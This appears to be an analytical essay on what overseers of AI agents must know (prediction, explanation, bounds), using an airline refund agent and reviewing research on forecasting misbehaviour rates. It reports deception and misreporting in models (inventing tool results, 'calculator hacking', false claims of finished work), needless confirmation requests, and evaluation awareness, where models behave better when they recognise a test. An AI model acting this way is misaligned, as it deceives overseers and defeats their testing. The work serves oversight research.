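# What an Overseer Must Know Before and After Authorizing AI Actions

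## Authorizing an AI action and the three kinds of knowledge

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions with software tools. It may search a database, change a record, send a message or make a payment. Conventional software does these things by following rules that a programmer wrote and can read. An agent built on a large language model turns a request in ordinary language into a plan, picks tools, and revises the plan as results come back. Nobody has written down in advance what it will do in a particular case.

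Someone must decide whether to let an AI system act. That decision is called authorization, and the overseer is the person or organization with the power to permit, refuse, limit or stop the system's actions. An overseer can know what the system will do, why it acted as it did, and what it cannot do. These three kinds of knowledge come from different methods, and an overseer may have one without the others. The practical question is which of them a responsible overseer needs before the system acts and which can wait until afterwards.

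Suppose an airline puts an agent in charge of refunds. The agent can issue refunds and email customers. For each request, it reads the customer's message, the booking and the airline's refund policy, then pays, declines or writes back with a question. It handles 100,000 requests a month, and the average refund is 200 dollars, so paying every request at that average would cost the airline 20 million dollars a month. Researchers already test agents on similar work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) discusses one such test, tau-bench, in which a service agent has to follow a company's policy while interpreting a request that leaves much unsaid.

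### What an overseer does

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operations or effects. The paper takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derives four conditions from it. The person must be able to make a real difference to the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own conduct, and want to do the job properly. For example, a refund manager whose stop button is broken fails the first condition, and one who cannot tell a fraudulent payment from a legitimate one fails the second.

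Under Sterz and colleagues' knowledge condition, an overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know which risk is imminent and what would reduce it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) ties this condition to monitoring, which includes awareness of the system's state, its outputs, the risks, and the likely consequences of intervening. Neither account specifies how much of that awareness must be forecast, explanation, or guarantee.

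Definitions of "oversight" vary. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and uses "oversight" for review after the fact and for governance. An overseer in the broad sense does both jobs. The refund manager who grants a permission in March will probably also read the complaints in April and decide whether to withdraw the permission.

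### One action, a standing permission, a release

An agent with valid login details for a payment system may still have no authority to pay a particular customer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is acting, from authorization, which determines whether the action is allowed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes authorization as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal, the party it acts for. Some mandates are much broader than others, and what the overseer has to know depends on how broad the mandate is.

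The narrowest form of authorization is approval of a single action. The agent proposes to pay a customer 180 dollars for a canceled flight, and a supervisor accepts or rejects the proposal. She hardly needs to predict what the agent will do, because she can see the proposed action, but she has to judge whether the payment is right. At two minutes each, reviewing 100,000 requests a month would take about 3,300 hours, the full-time work of some 20 people, and the airline presumably wanted an agent to save that work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. Properly reviewing every item would turn the job back into a series of individually approved decisions and defeat the purpose of delegating it.

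A standing permission covers a whole class of future actions, such as all refunds on flights that the airline itself canceled. The overseer therefore approves refunds before customers have requested them. Baum and colleagues propose that she set a "normative agenda" that states the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the triggers that send a case back to a human. She then inspects what happened and revises the agenda. They doubt that reviewing totals and averages can replace this, because some harms only emerge across many actions. In their example, the agent declines one meeting after another, each for a plausible reason, until a student has lost her supervision. A refund agent could similarly deny refunds to customers who write poor English, giving a plausible reason each time.

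Surapani and colleagues distrust broad permission granted up front and want each action authorized when the agent calls a tool. Their position is closer to standing permission than it seems, because the check at that moment can be a program applying rules that a person wrote earlier. For example, a manager can grant standing permission for payments, and software can test each payment against it. According to their review of the field, such checks are bad at enforcing limits on what individually permitted actions may add up to.

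Releasing a system is the broadest decision, because the supplier will never see most of the contexts in which the system acts. A supplier that built the refund agent might offer it to any airline that wants it, each with its own policies, customers and tools. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists questions that remain unsettled: when certification can happen once and when it must be ongoing, who watches for drift after deployment, who may suspend or revoke approval, and how these duties change when someone updates the agent or connects it to new tools. A supplier can switch the agent off if it runs on the supplier's own servers, but not if the supplier has published the model for download.

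### Acting responsibly, being liable and causing harm

Suppose the agent refunds 200 dollars to a customer who forged a medical certificate. The manager who granted the standing permission helped cause the loss, because the agent would not have paid without it. That alone does not show that she did anything wrong. Legal liability is a separate question, since the law sometimes holds careful people liable and often does not hold careless people liable if nobody was harmed.

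An overseer can make a sound decision that ends badly or a reckless one that goes well for years. Whether she acted responsibly therefore depends on what she knew when she granted the permission, what she could have found out, and whether that was enough for a permission of that size.

Responsibility seems to require knowledge. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is morally responsible when they have power over the system, sufficient knowledge and self-control. On this account, the title of overseer does not make someone responsible if their employer gives them no means to know what the agent is doing. The employer may still try to blame them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal scholar's warning that under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, the overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically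 prevent.

Baum and colleagues go further in arguing that the person who deploys an agent must answer for what it does, whether or not she is at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Answering for a harm here means giving reasons to the people it affected, and does not imply that she is to blame. They ask whether the manager's instructions, and her later inspection of the results, were adequate to her role, rather than whether she foresaw this particular forged certificate. That seems the right question when an agent makes thousands of decisions a day, and it makes her knowledge of the whole class of actions more important than her knowledge of any one.

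### The three kinds of knowledge

Predictive knowledge consists of justified expectations about what a system will do, or how often it will do it, under stated conditions. The airline might have good evidence that its agent wrongly pays one request in 10,000. It can then expect ten wrong payments a month, or about 2,000 dollars at the average refund, without knowing which ten requests they will be. The glossary in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes predictability from reliability because a failure can itself be predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same expected score, 62.5 percent, though for some it is much easier to tell in advance which situations they will handle badly.

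Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of what caused an action, and therefore of what would have changed it. For example, an agent might refuse a refund because the booking has a nonrefundable fare, in which case it would have granted the refund if the fare had been flexible. If it refused because the customer wrote in Spanish, it would have granted the refund if the customer had written in another language, even with the same fare.

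Bounding knowledge is knowledge that certain actions or outcomes cannot occur under stated conditions, whatever else the system does. For example, the refund agent cannot move a passenger to another flight, because it has no tool that changes bookings.

Simple notation makes the structural differences between these claims easier to see. Let *c* be a context, meaning everything the agent receives when it acts: the message, the booking, the policy and its instructions. Let *A*(*c*) be the action the agent takes in that context.

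Predictive: *P*(*a* | *c*) = *p*. In context *c*, the agent takes action *a* with probability *p*.

Explanatory: *A*(*c*) = *a*, but *A*(*c*′) ≠ *a*, where *c*′ is the same context with one feature changed and everything else held fixed.

Bounding means that for every context *c* in a stated set *S*, the action *A*(*c*) is not in *B*, the set of forbidden actions.

Language models usually involve some randomness, so the same context may produce different actions on different runs. The explanatory claim then becomes that changing the feature changes the probability of *a*. "Changing" here means that someone alters the feature, not merely that they come across a case where it differs. The bound holds only inside *S*, so if the airline later gives the agent a rebooking tool, the old guarantee no longer applies.

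### Hempel's thesis and the cases against it

An influential view in the philosophy of science treats two of these kinds of knowledge as one. It comes from Carl Hempel (1905–1997), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* describes as the principal proponent of the "covering law" theory of explanation. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument that derives an event from general laws and particular facts. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the column drops before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, leaving the mercury more room; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does. Anyone who had put those laws and facts together beforehand could have predicted the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore held that explaining and predicting differ only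 in a practical respect, whether the event has already happened.

If the thesis were right, an overseer who could explain the agent's past refunds would be able to predict its future ones, and an overseer who had forecast refunds well would also understand them. Hempel later divided the thesis into two claims, which face different objections: that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

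The barometer is a standard counterexample to the claim that predictions explain, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon describes it in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. A sharp drop in the reading is an excellent basis for forecasting a storm, but it does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. In the notation above, the probability of a storm given a low reading is high, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. Salmon adds that mariners before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon but had no explanation of them. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, considered a medical example. Small white spots inside the cheeks are a sign of measles, yet nobody would say that a patient ran a fever because he had the spots. Hempel wondered whether the link between the spots and the disease was really a law, and he left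 open the half of his thesis that says predictions explain.

He did defend the claim that explanations predict. He argued that any acceptable explanation of why something happened must show that it was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability. Michael Scriven's paresis case challenges this requirement. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that occurs only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, and Salmon gives a figure of about 25 percent for how many of those people develop it. The correct prediction for any one untreated patient is therefore that paresis will not occur, even though untreated syphilis explains it when it does.

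Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain paresis, since otherwise buying a ticket would explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes. A full explanation must include whatever put this patient among the minority of syphilis patients who develop paresis. In his skin cancer example, strong ultraviolet light causes cancer in only some people, so a proper explanation has to mention the person's sensitivity as well as the exposure. If doctors had an independent test for sensitivity, the same information would have supported a prediction. Salmon thought the paresis case was strong evidence against the broad form of the thesis, which includes statistical explanations, but not against the narrow form, in which the event follows from the premises by strict logic. Others sided with Hempel, including Angel, who in *Explanation and Prediction* called the attacks by Scriven and others a retrograde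 movement.

An overseer does not need philosophers to settle this question. On the definition given above, untreated syphilis explains the patient's paresis because treatment would have prevented it. This is true whether 25 percent or 2 percent of untreated patients develop paresis, and finding the actual percentage requires counting patients. Likewise, the airline may learn why its agent accepted one forged certificate and still not know how many forgeries the agent will accept next month.

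Hempel also conceded that in some explanations the event itself is an indispensable part of the only evidence for a key premise. Engineers may find metal fatigue in a bridge, for example, but only its collapse shows that the fatigue was severe enough to cause it. He called such explanations self-evidencing and insisted that they would have allowed a prediction if the missing fact had been available in time. Even if he was right, his claim is of little use to an overseer, who must decide before the event and without that fact.

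Explanation can still help with forecasting. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Heather Douglas declines to revive the symmetry thesis but suggests that explanation is a tool for generating new predictions. If the airline finds that the agent accepts any document with a hospital letterhead, it can make a new forecast from that finding, but it still has to test the forecast.

Knowledge of bounds is separate from both other kinds of knowledge. Suppose a user runs a locked-down program of unknown origin on a computer with no network connection, and the program can write to only one folder. She knows that it will not send an email, whatever input it receives, but she has no idea what it will write in the folder or why. From the bound, she can predict that each forbidden action has zero probability, but not how probable each permitted action is. For the refund agent, the permitted actions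 include every payment it might make.

A good forecast also doesn't supply a bound. Suppose the agent makes some disastrous mistake once in a million requests, at random. The airline has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a month of 100,000 requests without seeing the mistake, but should expect it about once every ten months. Explaining one bad payment doesn't supply a bound either, because other causes may lead to the same result. Complete knowledge of how the agent responds to every possible context would provide all three kinds of knowledge, but nobody overseeing a large language model has it.

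### Where the distinction comes from

People readily conflate these ideas. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability without being prompted.

The debate on military AI did much to separate predictability from understandability. In September 2020 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel's study of autonomous weapons and other military systems. It treats the two as separate characteristics, so that a system should do what people expect of it and should do so for intelligible reasons. According to its announcement, *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR commissioned the study because both words were still ambiguous even though diplomats were arguing over how far weapons should have these qualities. *On Controllability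 of AI* (2020) described unpredictability as related to unexplainability but not identical with it, and noted that an unpredictable system may still allow statistical forecasts that beat chance.

A speaker on a podcast by Article 36, a group that works on weapons law, argued that people who cannot sufficiently understand a system cannot sufficiently predict it either, and so cannot make sound legal judgments about its use. The barometer shows that this is not always true, because it allows prediction without understanding. But the argument is useful in practice when a system will meet situations unlike any in its test record, as weapons in war normally do and refund agents occasionally do.

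Bounding knowledge has separate origins in computer security and control engineering. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for a human to supervise, so engineers define the limits beforehand and build them into the controls. They note that this works when the designers have formally described the system and every scenario in which the limits must hold, but becomes impossible if the context changes or nothing constrains the scope of action.

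Prediction, explanation and bounds are categories for sorting evidence about AI systems, not an established doctrine in law, philosophy or computer science. The categories sometimes overlap, since a month of an airline's refund logs can both support a forecast and help an investigator trace a cause. But the logs cannot show that a certain kind of payment will never happen, however long the airline keeps them.

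## Predictive knowledge: what the system will do

Predictions about an AI agent vary in detail. An airline might predict that its agent will pay a particular customer 180 dollars, or only that it will wrongly pay about one request in 10,000. Overseers can seldom make detailed predictions, and many decisions do not require them.

### Four grains of prediction

The most detailed prediction specifies the exact action, including which tool the agent calls, for which customer, and with what amount. The randomness in language models makes exact actions hard to predict. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests agents on tasks that include airline customer service, found that they choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order. Agents that can solve a task also often fail on some runs. This unpredictability matters little to a supervisor who approves actions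 one by one.

A standing permission depends more on how often a behavior occurs, which lets the manager weigh the expected losses against the wages she saves. The Princeton results are mixed on whether the agent's own confidence can identify the requests that will go wrong. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than earlier models' did, but their ability to tell tasks they can solve from tasks they can't has improved on only some benchmarks.

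An overseer can also predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A club player facing a leading chess engine can be almost certain she will lose, but she cannot predict its moves. If she could, she would play as well as the engine does. She can predict the loss because she knows what counts as winning and how much stronger the engine is. An airline can likewise expect its agent to settle nearly every request without knowing which records it will open or what it will write. That may be enough for a standing permission if the airline does not care about the steps. But the rules of chess limit the engine to legal moves, whereas a forecast that the agent will settle every request places no limit on how it does so, and the agent could settle them all by paying everyone.

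Finally, an overseer may know what type of failure to expect but not how often it will happen. For example, a supplier may have found that its agent accepts forged medical certificates if they carry a hospital letterhead. This level of detail matters most for decisions about release. The supplier can't predict how many wrong payments each airline will make, because it doesn't know how many forgeries each one receives, but it can warn the airlines about the letterheads. An airline could then send every request with a medical certificate to a human. Negligence law is also mostly concerned with kinds of harm rather than exact events.

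### What a clean test record shows

Most evidence about rates comes from counting. Suppose the airline tests its agent on *n* requests and finds no wrong payments. If the true rate of wrong payments is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The airline can ask how large *p* would have to be to make a clean run a one-in-20 event:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

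*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

If an agent has no failures in *n* trials, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. After 100,000 trials without a failure, the agent could still be failing 3 times in 100,000. At the airline's volume, that is three wrong payments a month, or 600 dollars at the average refund, which the airline would accept. It would not accept the same rate if the failure were emailing one passenger's passport details to another. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, it would need three million trials without a failure, or 30 months of requests.

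Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than setting an upper limit on it. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a paper on engineering reliability, gives the rule that a failure probability near 10^−*r* takes about 10^(*r*+2) samples to estimate with an error of 10 percent. If the agent wrongly pays one request in 10,000, the airline needs about a million requests to measure that rate this precisely. A million requests would contain about 100 wrong payments, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 through chance.

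The arithmetic assumes that trials are independent. If the airline runs the same 1,000 requests 100 times each, it has 100,000 trials but has learned about only 1,000 requests. Failures also arrive in clusters when one fraudster finds a trick and shares it. The arithmetic also assumes that the agent stays the same and that someone notices each failure. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong payments, the ceiling doubles to 6/*n*. If engineers fix the agent after each failure and rerun the same requests until none fails, the final run mostly shows that the agent now handles those requests.

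The most important assumption is that the tests resemble use. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) build this assumption into their question by defining it for a program together with the inputs it meets in operation. Suppose 1 percent of the airline's real requests come with forged documents, its test set contains none, and the agent pays every forger. After 100,000 trials without an error, the airline could estimate a ceiling of three wrong payments a month while the agent actually makes 1,000, costing 200,000 dollars. More trials of the same kind would only lower the ceiling and make the airline more confident in it.

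### Replaying old conversations with a new model

One remedy is to draw the tests from real traffic. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has done this on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a user's message and keep everything up to that point, which they call the prefix.
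2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for every kind of misbehavior, and count how often each occurs. That frequency is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of which concern unsafe content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Another language model did the grading.

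They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first used adversarial prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relied on these prompts in its safety reports, but they cover only nine of the unsafe-content categories. For the second method, they assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

When the real rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation usually predicted correctly whether the behavior would become more or less common. It was right in 12 of 13 such cases (92 percent), while the adversarial prompts were right in 7 (54 percent). The simulation's lead was much smaller over all 27 comparable cases, where it was right in 20 and the adversarial prompts in 16. Three of the prompts' six misses among the 13 cases concerned extremism, where the prompts drew no unsafe answers from any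 of the models and so could not rank them.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were usually close. Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A correlation can be high even if every forecast is too low by the same factor, so the typical error is more useful to an overseer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. A true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or about 7.

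The forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the results were. These six categories include the best and the worst of them, in incidents per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
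| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming the previous model's rates. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If *K* of *N* responses show the behavior and the forecast was *p*, the penalty is

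−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Without false facts and calculator hacking, its average would have been lower too. It had the lower penalty in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. This is expected, because last month's figure is a better prediction when a rate has changed less. An overseer cannot use this pattern to choose a method, though, because she learns which rates have changed only after release.

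The timing of the forecasts also matters to anyone deciding before release. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The figures above come from the later set. The March forecasts had a lower average penalty than the adversarial prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). It was barely significant in the final analysis (*p* = 0.047), which includes corrections the team made after seeing the results.

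### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can fail because users start sending different messages, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the real model runs. Williams and colleagues separated the two by adding a third measurement. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, they replayed its own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Write *r*(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, *r*(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it continues its own, and *r*(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

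*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

Only the conversations change in the first factor on the right, so it measures the shift in what users send. The second factor keeps the conversations and the model the same, so any difference from 1 must come from the simulation. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below, the errors partly cancel.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main fault was generating the test responses with different software from what serves real users, a mismatch it has since corrected. The finding is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulation but cannot stop users from changing their habits. However, it comes from one series of chat models whose users did not change much between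 releases. Even while the same model was in use, misbehavior rates drifted from week to week, and in the median category this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An airline that tests a candidate agent on old refund requests cannot let it pay the customers again, and the bookings have changed since. OpenAI's researchers faced the same problem with about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used a coding agent. They had a second language model make up the response to each tool call, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated one as real 11.6 percent of the time. With all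 of it, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Replay also requires a record of past conversations, which a supplier may have but its customers may lack. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside auditor could still learn something from such forecasts. An airline buying its first refund agent could replay requests its human staff handled, though customers may write differently once they know software is reading their requests.

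The search for new misbehavior in step 3 predicts types of failure, but the evidence for it is weaker. It rests on one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found in retrospect that their search would have caught it before release. The search also has its own sampling limit, because a pattern has to recur before anyone recognizes it. When the researchers checked about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new types, they assumed they would notice any type that occurred at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out only new types that occur at a rate above about 3 in 100,000.

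### When a model recognizes the test

Even a test with realistic requests can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, threatens the assumption behind the 3/*n* rule, and a larger sample cannot fix the problem. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, 100,000 trials without a failure show that its failure rate is low in recognizable tests, but not that it is low with customers.

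Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations, citing giveaways such as exam-style questions. Second, they searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. These appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of alignment tests and 0.018 percent of real conversations. The third measure was "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about the oversight process, which appeared in 62 to 76 percent of alignment tests and 0.12 percent of real conversations. In the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

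Other models can tell the difference too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and replaying the end of the conversation with another model did not remove the effect. OpenAI's comparison largely avoids this problem because GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in all three conditions, but a supplier that replayed a competitor's conversations would still face it.

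A model may recognize a test without writing so in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes six models in which a simple classifier, reading only internal activity, could separate test prompts from real ones. This limits what a developer can conclude from a model's written statements. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares how often the developer's model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real traffic. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak tests, which try to trick the model into ignoring its rules. This suggests that the other tests look realistic, but it does not rule out that the model recognized them without mentioning it.

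It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, or in which direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved them substantially in the other.

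A small experiment on a newer model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that the model recognizes as a test could understate its cheating about fivefold.

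Developers have not yet supplied a correction. According to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated behavioral audit, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the report gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, an overseer knows that the measured rate may be biased but cannot adjust it.

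### Behaviors too rare to sample

Even when the model does not recognize a replay as a test, replay cannot reliably measure very rare behaviors. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, such as a mistake that occurs once in a million requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that had not yet occurred in testing. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the hundredth attempt, so each request has an "elicitation probability", the chance that a single response to it shows the bad behavior. A test with no failures may still include some requests with probabilities of 0.001 and others with 0.01. The researchers use how the highest probabilities grow with the size of the test to estimate how high they might be among a larger number of requests.

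Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Using a result from the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*k*).

They fit the constants *C* and *k* to the ten highest probabilities in the test and then extend the curve. Suppose the airline finds that one request in 100 has at least a 0.001 chance of drawing a wrong payment, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.01 chance. Then −ln *Q* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, while *n* rose tenfold. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold rise, it reaches 3.1 at *n* = 10,000 and 2.0 at *n* = 100,000, so *Q*(100,000) is about 0.13. In a month of 100,000 requests, the airline should therefore expect about one with at least a one-in-eight chance of drawing a wrong payment, even if its tests produced no wrong payments.

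Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. That is a wide margin, but it may be good enough for deciding whether a behavior will appear at all. They also showed that the total risk can be high even when no single request is dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many requests.

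For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular sentence, because measuring how often the model gave dangerous instructions in general would have taken too many runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) removed this limitation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and weight each answer to undo the distortion. If the original model gives answer *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the unsafe version gives it with probability *q*(*x*), each harmful answer counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The estimates were similar to those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000.

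Their results also show that trying each request only once reveals little. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When asked 10,000 times each, it answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once. Harmless-looking changes of wording mattered even more. One model had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 percent chance when the question was about how such beliefs "can be most potently spread". An airline that tests one phrasing of a fraudulent request therefore learns little about the others. The method needs access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues have tried it only on single questions, not on agents.

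*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents a method that outsiders can use because it needs only prompts and responses. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and so on for five stages, the last stage has a probability of one in 100,000, but each stage takes few samples to measure. The researchers estimated the probability of runaway answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4, with as few as 200 queries. However, their prompts come from a mathematical construction rather than from users, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

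*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also concentrates its sampling on inputs that tend to cause failure, and measures error rates between 0.1 and 0.01 percent to within about 1 percent of their value. Methods like these make rare events much easier to measure, but they still assume that people will use the system as they did in testing. Jones and colleagues drew their test requests and simulated deployment from the same source, and left the effect of a change in users to later work. Fraudsters adapting to the agent would be such a change.

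All these estimates also require someone to specify the bad behavior first so that a grader can recognize it. Explaining why a model fails may suggest new behaviors to look for, but past traffic will not contain every situation that matters. If the supplier gives the refund agent a new tool for issuing travel vouchers, none of the airline's old conversations will show what the agent does with it.

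## Explanatory knowledge: why the system acted

Suppose an airline cancels a flight and its AI agent refuses a passenger a refund. The passenger wrote in Spanish and held a nonrefundable fare, but the policy entitles her to the money because the airline canceled. The manager may already have a good estimate of how often the agent wrongly refuses refunds. To prevent the next wrongful refusal, the manager also needs to know what caused this one, and might get four kinds of answer.

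### Four things called an explanation

The agent can state a reason. It may have told the passenger that her fare does not qualify, or written something similar in its chain of thought, the working notes many models produce before answering.

An engineer can look for the feature of the input that changed the agent's decision. If she sends the same request in English and the agent pays, then the language affected the decision, regardless of what the agent wrote about fares.

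A researcher who can see inside the model may find a mechanism. For example, Spanish text might trigger the same internal activity as text about fraud and so make a refusal more likely.

The supplier, which has the training records, may find an earlier cause. Perhaps most of the Spanish requests in the training examples were fraudulent, and the model learned to refuse requests in Spanish.

The language of the request, the internal activity and the training examples could all be causes of the same refusal. The agent's stated reason is a claim about those causes and may be false. Each cause has a different possible repair. The airline could translate messages before the agent reads them, while the supplier could try to suppress the internal activity or retrain the model on better examples. An airline that rents a model can usually read the agent's stated reasons and experiment with its inputs,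 but can't inspect the model's internals or training.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) retells a real case in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its training data into English but left the responses in the original language. Research on such training causes is also becoming more quantitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

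### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

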